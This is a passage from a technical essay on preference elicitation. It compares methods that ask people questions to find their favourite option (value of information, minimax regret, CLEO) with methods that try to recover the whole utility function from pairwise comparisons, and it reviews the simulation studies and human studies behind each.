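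The argument also assumes that a rough utility function is good enough to choose with. Campigotto and colleagues give the example of a person whose true utility is "not all of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃". For a house, φ₁ could be a busy road, φ₂ the lack of a garage and φ₃ a long walk to the metro. The buyer can put up with any two of these but not all three, so seven of the eight possible combinations suit her equally well. If the program learns only "not φ₁", it will recommend a house on a quiet road, which is certain to be one of her favourites. The learned rule is wrong about three of the eight combinations, because it gives a lower utility to houses on busy roads that she would be just as happy with. This error does her no harm as long as some house on a quiet road is for sale. If there is none, the rule gives all the remaining houses the same utility, and the program may recommend one with all three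 faults.

Earlier papers made the same point. In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier observed that some parts of a utility function affect the quality of a decision more than others, so a program should weigh the effort of each question against how much it might improve the decision. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh built a tool that helps digital artists find the right settings for rendering a material, and considered it "needlessly expensive" to model the artist's valuation of every setting accurately.

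### What a question is worth

Value of information turns this idea into a calculation. The program uses the Bayesian method described earlier and would recommend the house with the highest expected utility. The value of a question is then

expected utility of the recommendation after the answer − expected utility of the recommendation now

Suppose the agent knows that house A is worth 7 to the buyer and that house B is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. B is worth 6 on average, so without another question the agent recommends A and she gets 7. If the agent first asks her to compare the houses, half the time she will pick B and get 10, and otherwise she will pick A and get 7. Her average is then 8.5, so the question is worth 1.5.

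Now suppose that two other houses, D and E, are each worth less than 5, and the agent has no idea which of them she likes better. Asking her to compare D and E would also settle a fifty-fifty question, but her answer would not improve the recommendation, because the agent would recommend neither. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) distinguishes two ways to choose questions. An agent that uses mutual information picks the question expected to reduce its uncertainty about the person's utility the most, however good or bad the options are. An agent that uses value of information picks the question expected to improve the recommendation the most, and can stop when no question would improve it enough to justify asking.

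Errors make questions less valuable. If the buyer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, comparing A with B is worth 0.7 instead of 1.5. At 40% the comparison is worth nothing, because even if she picks B, B's expected utility is only 6.8 and the agent would still recommend A. But if the agent asked twice, with independent errors, and she picked B both times, B's expected utility would be 7.5 and the agent would recommend B. Two questions can therefore be worth asking when one is not, and a program that looks only one question ahead will miss this. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) acknowledges that planning the whole sequence would be better, but looks only one question ahead because the best plan is very difficult to compute.

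Guo and Sanner made the calculation fast enough to use while a customer waits. They describe each option by a few attributes, give every possible value of an attribute its own weight, and represent the uncertain estimate of each weight with a separate bell curve. To update these estimates, they adapted TrueSkill, a system that rates game players from the results of team matches. Options take the place of teams, and their attribute values take the place of players. After each answer, the program raises the weights of the chosen option's attribute values and lowers those of the rejected option's, but doesn't change the weights of values that both options share.

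To choose a question, the program first calculates the expected loss in utility from recommending its current best option instead of each other option. The largest of these losses measures how risky it would be to stop now, and the most valuable question is the one expected to reduce it the most. With 20 options there are 190 possible pairs, and checking them all took about 10 seconds per question. Checking only the 19 pairs that include the current best option took one second, and from the third question on, the full search always chose one of those 19. The fastest version, which took two milliseconds, compares the current best option with the option that gives the largest expected loss.

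Guo and Sanner tested these rules on simulated customers choosing among 120 computers or 506 houses, and rules based on value of information reduced the loss fastest. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes even the faster versions as impractical for catalogues of millions of items, where the program would need to check millions of pairs before each question.

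Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, found that under very general conditions, the best set of options to recommend together is also the best set to ask about, as long as the program looks one question ahead and its only goal is to improve its recommendation. Such a program can show only attractive options without learning less. In the example above, if the agent offers the buyer both A and B and lets her take whichever she likes, she gets 8.5 on average, the same as if the agent asks first and recommends afterwards.

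### Limiting the worst case

Value of information needs a probability for every possible utility function. Minimax regret needs only a list of the functions that are still possible. Regret is the utility the buyer loses by taking the recommended house instead of her true favourite. For each house x, the program imagines the least favourable case, meaning the utility function u and the rival house x′ that make the regret as large as possible, and then recommends the house for which this worst case is mildest:

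minimax regret = min over x of max over x′ and u of [u(x′) − u(x)]

Suppose the agent knows all the buyer's weights from the first example except the garden weight, which could be anything from 0 to 12. House A has no garden and a utility of −23. House B has a utility of −28 plus the garden weight, and house C has −30 plus the garden weight. If the agent recommends A, the worst case is a garden weight of 12, which makes B better by 7. If it recommends B, the worst case is a weight of 0, which makes A better by 5. If it recommends C, the worst case is also a weight of 0, which makes A better by 7. The agent should therefore recommend B, because the buyer then loses at most 5.

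A natural next question is whether the buyer prefers the recommended house, B, or A, the rival from its worst case. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) calls this pair the current solution, and describes the strategy as very effective at reducing regret with few questions. If the buyer picks A, her garden weight must be below 5, so A is the best house whatever the exact weight is, and the minimax regret is zero. The agent has found her favourite with one question, though the most she would pay for a garden could still be anything from nothing to almost €50,000.

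In the general procedure that *RIGA* (2023) describes, the program keeps asking questions until the minimax regret falls below a chosen tolerance. Neither CLEO, Campigotto and colleagues' algorithm, nor Guo and Sanner's method offers such a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the options on the list. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a small regret for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, whereas accurate weights do. If a copy of house A with a garden came onto the market for €30,000 more, the agent could no longer be sure that A was best, and recommending it could leave her with up to 2 less utility than the best choice.

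Campigotto and colleagues raise a different objection, that the guarantee depends on every answer being right. Suppose the buyer's true garden weight is 8 and she picks A by mistake. The program rules out every weight above 5, including the true one, and reports that A can't be beaten, though she would gain 3 by taking B. The program then stops, so no later question will reveal the mistake.

Later methods allow for wrong answers. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) lets each answer be wrong by some amount of utility, with a limit on the total across all answers. If the limit is 1, the buyer's choice of A shows only that her garden weight is below 6, so recommending A could still leave her up to 1 unit of utility worse off. The guarantee is weaker, but it holds as long as her errors stay within the limit. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*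 (2020) instead averages the regret over a probability distribution on the weights, so a wrong answer makes the true weights less likely without ruling them out.

### How CLEO chooses its questions

Guo and Sanner's method gives each attribute its own weight, so it can't represent a buyer who values a garden only where there is no park. CLEO uses the logical combinations described earlier as features. It also composes its own options from a catalogue of attributes, which makes it suitable for a buyer who wants to build a house and is choosing the location and design. Some requirements are hard constraints, such as a maximum budget, and the program never shows her an option that breaks one. It then works as follows:

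1. The program generates three feasible houses at random, and the buyer puts them in order.
2. The program fits weights to all the answers so far, using a ranking support vector machine with a 1-norm penalty that sets most weights to zero.
3. An exact solver finds the feasible house with the highest learned utility, and the program recommends it. If the buyer is satisfied, the process ends.
4. Otherwise the solver looks for the best house that meets at least one condition the first house fails. If the first house meets every condition with a learned weight, the second only has to be different.
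5. In both houses, the program gives random values to any attribute that plays no part in the learned function or in a hard constraint.
6. The buyer compares the two houses, and the program returns to step 2 with one more answer.

The solver handles conditions that mix logic with arithmetic, such as "a garden, or less than 500 metres to a park". It treats each condition as true or false, finds a combination that meets the logical requirements, and then checks whether any numbers fit. If none do, it rules out that combination and tries another. If some do, it searches again for a house with a higher total weight, and it stops when no better house is possible. The result is guaranteed to be the best house under the learned function, but not necessarily under the buyer's true one.

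Suppose the learned function gives a buyer's wish for "low crime and close to my parents" a weight of 3 and her wish for "garden" a weight of 2, and no house within her budget has both. The solver's first choice is a house in a low-crime area near her parents. Its second choice must meet the condition that the first fails, so that house has a garden. Asking the buyer to choose between them tests whether the program has ranked the two wishes correctly, using houses she might actually want.

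The random values in step 5 help the program find wishes it has missed. If neither condition involves cycling paths, one house may get them and the other not. A buyer who doesn't care about cycling won't notice the difference, but if she does care, her answers will start to conflict with the learned weights, and a later fit may include cycling paths. Without this step, the program could keep showing her variations on the same two wishes.

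### What the simulations found

Campigotto and colleagues tested CLEO on simulated people. For each person, they drew a handful of conditions at random, gave each condition a weight between 1 and 100, and measured how much of the best possible utility the person would lose by taking the recommended option. The first task was to schedule five jobs, with conditions about which jobs overlap. With few conditions, CLEO found the best schedule in fewer than 35 comparisons. With nine conditions, it needed 64 on average, though the loss was within 5.5% after 40. The housing task had 15 attributes, 10 hard constraints and a price that depended on the other attributes. CLEO needed 22 comparisons on average with three conditions and 69 with nine.

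For a comparison with Guo and Sanner's method, they simplified the task to attributes that are either present or absent, and let the weights be negative as well as positive:

| Attributes | Possible options | CLEO | Guo and Sanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | Best option after 7 comparisons | Best option after 9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Best option after 25 | Loss above 10% after 50 |
| 15 | 32,768 | Loss below 1% after 38 | Loss above 22.3% after 50 |

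With ten attributes, CLEO's loss is within 2% after 16 comparisons, compared with about 19% for Guo and Sanner's method. This is weak evidence for learning to optimise, because both methods aim only for the best option. The gap more likely comes from the features. The simulated people valued combinations of up to three attributes, which CLEO can represent exactly. Guo and Sanner's method can't, because it gives each attribute an independent weight, and asking more questions can't fully correct for this. In the two larger cases, Campigotto and colleagues also had to use the fastest version of that method's rule for choosing questions, because the better versions were too slow.

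The simulated people suited CLEO in other ways too. Each cared about no more than nine conditions, all of the form that CLEO searches for, so the assumption that most weights are zero was true by construction. The simulated people also made few serious mistakes. Campigotto and colleagues gave the noise a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about 3.2), while weights went up to 100. With that much noise, a person picks the worse of two houses about 1% of the time when their utilities differ by 10, and almost never when they differ by 50. The tests therefore show that CLEO can cope with confusion between nearly equal houses, but not how it copes with a tired buyer who clicks on a much worse house.

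Even under these conditions, some buyers did badly. Across the 400 housing runs with three conditions, the interquartile range of the loss was 70.8% when CLEO's median loss had fallen to zero. Since a loss can't be negative, the lower quartile was also zero, which puts the upper quartile at 70.8%. So in a quarter of the runs, the recommended house lost the buyer at least 70.8% of the utility she could have had. After 40 comparisons, the interquartile range was still 45.4%.

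Campigotto and colleagues traced this to runs that started badly and never recovered, because the questions weren't informative enough to correct the learned function. This is a risk for any program that asks mainly about the options it already rates highly. The hard constraints may have made the problem worse. Step 5 randomises only attributes that appear in no hard constraint, and in the housing task that left just one of the 15, cycling and walking facilities. The program therefore had little chance of finding a preference it had missed.

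CLEO also relies on the buyer to decide when to stop, and a buyer who has never seen a better house may be satisfied too early. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) gives a more explicit stopping rule. Its program, ALEC, uses no features and asks the person how many times better one option is than another, which is harder than just saying which is better. After every answer, it ranks the options again and asks about the current leader and the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it. It stops when the probability of losing more than a chosen share of utility is low enough.

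In their simulations, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek set the tolerated loss at 5% and the accepted probability of exceeding it at 10%. After an initial set of comparisons, they allowed the program up to two more for every option. The stopping rule saved between 11% and 36% of these extra comparisons. When the rule ended a run, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of cases, which is within the 10% limit. This guarantee depends on a reasonable assumption about how noisy the answers are.

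### Aiming for quality or for information

A fairer test of learning to optimise would change only how the program chooses its questions, keeping the features and fitting method the same. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) ran something close to this in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*. To choose a question, their method uses a pool of 10,000 options prepared in advance instead of a solver, which cuts the time to a few milliseconds. The method belongs to a line of work that Passerini, one of CLEO's creators, continued.

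The program fits 25 sets of weights to the same answers, each from a different starting point. An option's average utility across the 25 shows how good it probably is, and the spread shows how uncertain the program is about it. Each option gets a score that combines the two, with the emphasis on uncertainty at the start and on quality later, and the program asks about options with high scores. Defresne and colleagues compared this rule with versions that use only the spread or only the average. The simulated users were configuring a computer, and each run lasted 100 comparisons:

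| Options chosen for | Average loss at the end | Comparisons until the average loss fell below 10% | Users who got an option as good as their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 8.0% | 78 | 45% |
| Quality only | 2.7% | 55 | 60% |
| Both | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |

Asking only about uncertain options, which is closer to learning the whole function, led to about three times the loss of asking only about good ones. Among these simulations, this is the most direct support for the view. The combined rule did better still, particularly in how many users got an option as good as their best, so a program shouldn't ask only about the options it currently rates highest. The experiment measured only the loss from the final choice, not how accurately each rule learned the whole function.

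Defresne and colleagues' method also outperformed two older methods from the same line of work. In the computer task, its average loss was 2.2%, compared with 4.9% and 6.6% for the older methods. In a task of planning a delivery route with 10 stops, it needed 20 comparisons to bring the loss below 10%, while the one older method that could handle the task needed 66. But Defresne and colleagues too relied on simulated users. In the computer task, they set 80% of each user's weights to zero. In the route task, they drew each user's five weights from a distribution that makes the weights nearly equal, so the users hardly differed in taste. The program's starting guesses also centred on equal weights, so it started close to the answer.

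### Tests with real people

*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the error-tolerant method from *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* on people recruited online. The participants imagined working at a hospital during the pandemic and chose between policies for allocating critical care beds. Each of the 25 policies was described by features such as the number of life-years saved and the chances of survival for different age groups. Everyone answered ten comparisons the method chose and ten chosen at random, with a few unrelated puzzles between the two sets. Half the participants got the random set first. The program then used the same rule to recommend one policy from each set of ten answers, and participants said which of the two policies was better.

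Of the 193 participants whose answers passed the quality checks, 94 preferred the policy from the chosen questions, 61 preferred the policy from the random ones, and 38 had no preference. Johnston and colleagues report the difference of 33 people as a 21% advantage among the 155 who had a preference, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten well-chosen questions led to a better recommendation than random questions did for about half of all participants, a worse one for about a third, and an equally good one for the rest.

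This real but modest gain shows that choosing questions with the recommendation in mind can work outside simulations. It doesn't settle the argument with those who want to learn the whole function, because the comparison was with random questions, which they wouldn't use either. The participants were also judging policies that would never affect them, and about half didn't work in healthcare. They took 6.5 minutes on average to answer all 21 comparisons and the puzzles. At that pace, the 69 comparisons CLEO needed for a buyer with nine conditions would take more than 20 minutes, which is a lot to ask of the impatient people the method is meant for.

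Johnston and colleagues don't claim that either recommended policy was the participant's favourite of the 25, since checking this would have required a complete ranking. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) did ask for one in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*. Their system used minimax regret to help students find a place to rent, and they tested it with 40 people. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, each participant ranked all 100 apartments, then compared those the system had rated highly with those at the top of their own list. This design can show whether a program has found someone's true favourite, but participants have to put in all the effort that the program is supposed to save.

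## The case for recovering the whole utility function

Finding the buyer's favourite house is enough only if the houses on offer, her budget and her circumstances stay the same. The support vector machine in the earlier example put houses A, B and C in the right order. Suppose the bank now cuts her loan, so she can no longer afford A or B, and a new house F comes onto the market. F costs the same as C and also has a garden. It is in a low-crime area, but 2 kilometres further from her parents and 1 kilometre further from the kindergarten. By her true weights, F scores 4 higher than C, a difference worth €40,000 to her. But the learned function ranks C above F because it puts nearly all its weight on distance.

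A program like CLEO could ask the buyer more questions, but another system that uses the learned function may have nobody to ask, as when a reward model rates millions of replies that no person has compared. Accurate weights also make the effort of answering the questions easier to justify, since one set of answers can serve many decisions.

People can also inspect the weights and correct them. The learned function in the example gives gardens a weight of −0.12. The buyer would object if she saw that weight, but the recommendation of house A would not have alerted her to the error, because A was her favourite.

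### Predicting answers and recovering weights

A function can be right about new options in two ways, and Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, worked out when each is achievable. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of known features. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, with more always at least as good as less, so price would have to become cheapness. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The two goals are to make these errors small:

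prediction error = P(the learned and true functions disagree about a random pair)

weight error = (ŵ₁ − w₁)² + (ŵ₂ − w₂)² + … + (ŵₘ − wₘ)²

Here ŵ is the learned list of weights and w is the true list. The random pair comes from the same source as the training pairs, and the prediction has to match the person's true utilities, not her answer, which may be mistaken.

Ge and colleagues call a goal efficiently learnable if some method can bring the error below any chosen ε, with a chance of failure no higher than any chosen δ, for every possible source of pairs. The number of comparisons the method needs may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, 1/ε and 1/δ.

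If the buyer never makes a mistake, prediction is efficiently learnable. The proof uses the equivalence with classification described earlier. Weights that mispredict more than a fraction ε of all pairs would probably get at least one answer wrong in a long list of training comparisons, so weights that fit every answer probably predict well. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε.

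Ordinary noise breaks this guarantee. Under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the chance of a correct answer falls smoothly towards 50% as the difference in utility between two options approaches zero. Ge and colleagues imagine a source that keeps supplying the same pair of almost identical options. If two houses differ in utility by 0.01, a buyer who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better one 50.25% of the time, and the agent would need more than 100,000 answers to be 95% sure that the majority is right. The number of answers needed grows without limit as the difference shrinks.

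This result is less damaging than it sounds. The prediction error gives equal weight to mistakes about nearly identical houses and mistakes about very different ones, even though choosing the worse of two nearly identical houses lowers the buyer's utility by only 0.01. The proof also assumes that every pair compared is a near-tie.

Prediction becomes efficiently learnable again if near-ties are rare enough. The requirement, called the Tsybakov noise condition, is that for every t up to ½

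P(chance of a wrong answer ≥ ½ − t) ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α))

where A and α are constants. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong answer exceeds 45% only when two utilities are within about 0.2 of each other. If the features are spread out smoothly, without bunching, few pairs can fall into such a narrow band, and the share shrinks at a polynomial rate as the band gets narrower. Ge and colleagues show that both standard noise models then meet the condition, and an existing classification algorithm does the rest.

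But the spread has to be smooth in every direction, which excludes yes-or-no features such as having a garden. The polynomial can also have a high degree, so learning that is efficient in this sense may still take far more answers than one person will give. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) similarly find that the number of comparisons needed depends on the margin (how clearly one option beats the other) and on how well the compared pairs connect all the options.

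### Perfect predictions from the wrong weights

Recovering the weights is harder, even if the buyer never makes a mistake. Suppose she cares only about cheapness and safety, and in every pair the agent shows her, one house is both cheaper and safer, so she always picks it. A function with all its weight on cheapness predicts every answer correctly, and so does one with all its weight on safety. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least half that distance from one of them, and its weight error is at least ½ if those are her true weights. More pairs of this kind can't lower that bound, even though the prediction error is zero from the start.

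So good predictions on familiar pairs are no evidence that the weights are right. Ge and colleagues' proof uses an extreme source of pairs, but the difficulty is more general. An answer without noise shows only which side of a boundary the true weights lie on. To estimate the weights precisely, the learner needs boundaries close to them on every side, and a learner that cannot choose its pairs may never get those boundaries.

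An earlier result seems to contradict this. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that maximum likelihood does find the weights if answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons and m features, their bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / n)

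where C is a constant and Σ is the average, over all the pairs shown, of each difference vector multiplied by its own transpose. The square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the learned utility gap between the two options of a pair. The bound therefore guarantees accurate gaps for pairs like the ones in the data, and four times as many comparisons halve it.

That implies accurate weights only if the difference vectors vary in every direction. Those in the earlier example didn't, which is why the buyer's answers couldn't separate the weights for the two distances. An error that trades these weights off in the right proportion changes no gap, so it adds nothing to the left-hand side, however large it is. The usual test is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which measures how much the gaps respond to the change in weights that affects them least. If this eigenvalue is λ, the distance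 between ŵ and w is at most the bound divided by √λ. When only one pair in a hundred differs in having a garden, λ is at most 0.01, so the bound for the weights is at least ten times the bound for the gaps.

Variation alone doesn't explain the contrast, however. Even if one house in each pair were both cheaper and safer, the agent's pairs could vary in every direction, since that house might be much cheaper and slightly safer in one pair and the reverse in the next. Maximum likelihood could then recover the weights of a Bradley–Terry buyer, though not those of a buyer who never errs, because a Bradley–Terry buyer's weights affect how often she picks the worse house. Suppose one house is better by 1 on cheapness and by 0.2 on safety. A Bradley–Terry buyer who cares only about cheapness picks it 73% of the time, and one who cares only about safety picks it 55% of the time.

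Ge and colleagues extend Zhu and colleagues' result to some other noise models, but the learner must still know the shape of the noise. Zhu and colleagues' full bound also worsens exponentially as the possible utilities grow relative to the noise, because the buyer then makes almost no mistakes for the learner to measure.

A program that picks the option with the highest learned utility can choose badly even if the learned gaps between options are accurate on average. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which this choice loses at least 0.1 of utility on average, no matter how many comparisons the program has. The program can badly overestimate the utility of an option that rarely appears in the data, and picking the maximum favours overestimated options. To correct this, they subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each option's learned utility, which makes the loss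 shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They see a similar precaution in language-model training, where developers keep the trained model close to its starting point.

This supports the worry about reusing a rough utility function, but it also supports the other side, because a cautious program can choose well without accurate weights as long as the data cover the best option.

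### Questions that cut the set of weights

A learner that chooses its own pairs can avoid the gaps in coverage. Suppose again that only cheapness and safety matter, with weights w and 1 − w. At first w could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent asks the buyer to compare house P, which is cheaper, with house Q, which is safer, and picks new houses for each question:

| P compared with Q | She prefers P if | Her answer | Range left for w |
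|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper by 0.5, less safe by 0.5 | w > 0.5 | P | 0.5 to 1 |
| Cheaper by 0.2, less safe by 0.6 | w > 0.75 | Q | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Cheaper by 0.3, less safe by 0.5 | w > 0.625 | P | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Each answer halves the set of possible weights, so ten answers narrow w to a range of less than 0.001. A pair in which P is both cheaper and safer would not narrow the range.

Ge and colleagues' method does the same for longer lists of weights, halving the range in one direction at a time. With m features there are m − 1 directions, because the weights add up to 1. For ten features, about 50 error-free answers are enough to get within 0.05 of the true weights, and halving that distance takes nine more answers. This is the most encouraging result for recovering the whole function.

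If the buyer makes errors, the method asks each question many times and uses the majority answer. When there is no clear majority, she must be nearly indifferent, so her weights lie close to the boundary and the search in that direction can stop. Ge and colleagues prove that this version is also efficient in their sense, but it still needs far more answers than a person could give. With standard Bradley–Terry noise, ten features and 95% confidence, the formula in their proof gives about 1.6 million repetitions of each question, or about 4,000 if the noise were a twentieth of the size. The formula is a cautious upper estimate, but it also assumes that errors are independent across repetitions, and a buyer who remembers her last answer will just repeat it.

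Ge and colleagues' formula doesn't support their claim that this rate is much better than the rate for pairs the learner can't choose. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the number of repetitions grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is now the allowed distance from the true weights, and Zhu and colleagues' bound requires no faster growth. With noisy answers, choosing the pairs lets the learner cover every direction, but this proof doesn't show that the learner also needs fewer answers.

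The method also needs options with exactly the right features. An estate agent can show only houses that exist, and nobody knows how to write a chatbot reply to match a given list of a neural network's internal features. Robotics is a better fit, because a program can compose the behaviours to be compared. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) does this for driving. The program generates two short drives, and a person picks the better one. Sadigh and colleagues chose the questions carefully partly because the learned function depends strongly on the situations that come up in training. In simulated driving, the program approached the true function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't compose new ones. They also tried it with real people.

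Their program picks the pair expected to remove the most volume from the set of possible weights. It uses the Bayesian updating described earlier, and the volume removed is the total probability that the lists of weights lose before the program rescales their probabilities.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out a flaw in this rule. If the two options are identical, every list gives each answer a 50% chance, so every list loses half its probability. No question can be expected to remove more, so the rule counts this pointless question among the best possible. Sadigh and colleagues' method works in practice only because the search usually settles on some other question first.

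Even when the options differ, the rule can favour questions that are too hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be right. Asking about 4.9 and 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody can tell these speeds apart. Asking about 2 and 8 would split it at the same point, and most people could answer.

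They replace volume with information gain, which is the same as the mutual information described earlier:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if her weights were known

The first term is the learner's uncertainty and the second is the person's. For identical options both are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. Suppose instead that half the possible lists put one option ahead by 3 and the other half put it behind by 3. The learner can't predict the answer, but the person is 95% sure of it, so the gain is 0.72 bits. If the gaps were only 0.1, the gain would be 0.002 bits. Under this rule, the learner can stop when no question would gain enough to justify the time and effort it takes.

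Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 100 simulated people in each of four tasks, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a task with a real robot, and gave each person 15 questions from each rule. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also saw the behaviour that each learned function rated best, and preferred the behaviour from the function learned through information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a fuller account of this work, reports the same advantage.

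These are good reasons to prefer information gain to volume removal. They don't show that learning the whole function is better than learning only the best option, because neither rule is designed to find only the best option. The samples were also small, and participants ranked the features first, which made their answers more consistent than most people's would be.

### The model of how people choose

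All these methods need a model that links utilities to answers, and critics can object that the recovered weights are only as accurate as that model. Pukdee and colleagues show that when a person's answers don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit converges, with unlimited data, to the version of that model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which questions the learner asked as well as on the person.

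In Xing's example, a utility function fitted to equal numbers of trials for each pair ranked house B first, although the buyer preferred A to both of the other houses. If the agent had asked about A and B ten times as often as about the other pairs, the fitted function would have ranked A first. The buyer's preferences are the same in both cases, so at most one of these functions can be correct. This is a problem for learners that choose their own pairs, because they deliberately ask about some pairs more often than others.

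The best reply is that the model of choice can be improved like any other part of the method. Researchers can test it on answers they have held back. Programs that look only for the best option also need such a model, though they can tolerate larger errors in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that a better model can pay off. Researchers who train robots from comparisons usually show people two short stretches of behaviour and assume that they prefer the one that collects more reward. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge instead how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible:

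shortfall = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total possible from the end)

Knox and colleagues call this regret, though they apply it to a stretch of behaviour rather than a recommendation. Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and starts 4 steps from its destination. If it drives 2 steps closer, its shortfall is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. If it drives 2 steps away, its shortfall is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Both drives score −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The shortfall model predicts a 98% chance that they prefer the drive towards the destination.

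To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which the van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small gains and losses along the way. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 answers from 50 people. They measured each model's average logistic loss on answers it had not been fitted to:

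| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing 50% every time | 0.69 |
| Reward collected | 0.62 |
| Shortfall | 0.57 |

The shortfall model predicts people's answers better, but neither model predicts them well. A model that gave each actual answer a probability of about 57% would have a loss of 0.57, compared with about 54% for a loss of 0.62. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer that the two drives were equally good.

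With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the shortfall model led more often than the usual model to a reward function whose best behaviour was close to the true best. With 181 or more, both models always got that close. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the usual model, which did worse than a van moving at random without those pairs.

They also prove that the usual model can learn a function that rewards behaviour that defeats the purpose of a task. If two drives have the same number of steps, adding 2 points to every step changes neither the difference between their totals nor the predicted answer. But it turns a penalty of 1 point per step into a bonus of 1 point, and a van trained on that function would stay away from its destination to keep collecting the bonus. The shortfall model avoids this because the change alters which behaviour is best. Given unlimited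 answers about every possible pair, it recovers a function with the same best behaviour as the true one. This is less than recovering the weights, since two functions can have the same best behaviour in one task but not in the next.

The experiment's setup favours the shortfall model in one respect, because the participants had learned the rules and could often recognise good driving. People with less experience of a task may not know what the best behaviour is. The participants were also applying a scoring system they had just learned, and they may judge differently when they follow their own tastes.

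A buyer may pick a small house because it has room for an extension. A program whose only feature is current floor area would wrongly infer that she likes small houses, and the error would affect every later decision it made.

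## Whether people compare more reliably than they score

The agent could ask the buyer to score each house out of 10 instead of comparing them. If she gives A a 7, B a 6 and C a 4, her scores provide the order of the houses and the gaps between them. With 100 houses, 100 scores would put them all in order apart from ties, whereas a full ranking from comparisons can take 525 or more. Even so, nearly all the methods described so far ask for comparisons, and Campigotto and colleagues switched from scores to comparisons while developing CLEO.

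The main reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores is distrust of the scores. People have no natural unit for how much they like a house. A buyer may give 8 out of 10 to the first pleasant house she sees, then find that the fifth is far better and have only 9 and 10 left to show the difference. After twenty viewings, she may also score more harshly. In a comparison, that harshness applies equally to both houses, so her answer should stay the same.

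Scales also differ between people. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) considers two reviewers who each score a different conference paper. If one gives a 7 and the other a 6, the first paper may be better, or the first reviewer may be more generous. The usual remedy is to ignore the numbers and keep only each reviewer's ranking. But differences in scale matter mainly when someone pools several people's scores. A buyer who never gives more than 7 can still rank the houses correctly if she uses her scale consistently. With a single buyer, the risks are that her scale drifts and that each score contains some random error.

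Defenders of scores reply that scores seem to contain everything comparisons do, as well as the sizes of the gaps. If A scores 7 and B scores 6, for example, A beats B by 1. The data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data cannot add information about what the data measure, appears to settle the matter. If it does, an agent with scores can never be worse off than one with comparisons, because it could always discard the extra information.

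### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this reasoning holds for people. They ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned each worker either to answer every question with a number or to see the same questions in pairs and pick the one with the larger answer. In five experiments, the questions had right answers. Workers judged how much of a box a circle filled, people's ages from photographs, distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of piano notes. In the other two, they judged the originality, clarity and relevance of advertising taglines, and the relevance of images to the search term "Internet".

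To put both groups on the same footing, Shah and colleagues turned each worker's scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. A tie counted as half an error. For the taglines and images, which have no right answer, "error" means the share of answers on which workers disagreed with each other. A year later, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, published the experiments again with several figures changed. The table gives both versions, with comparing first and scoring second in each cell:

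| Task | Error, 2014 | Error, 2015 | Median seconds, 2014 | Median seconds, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
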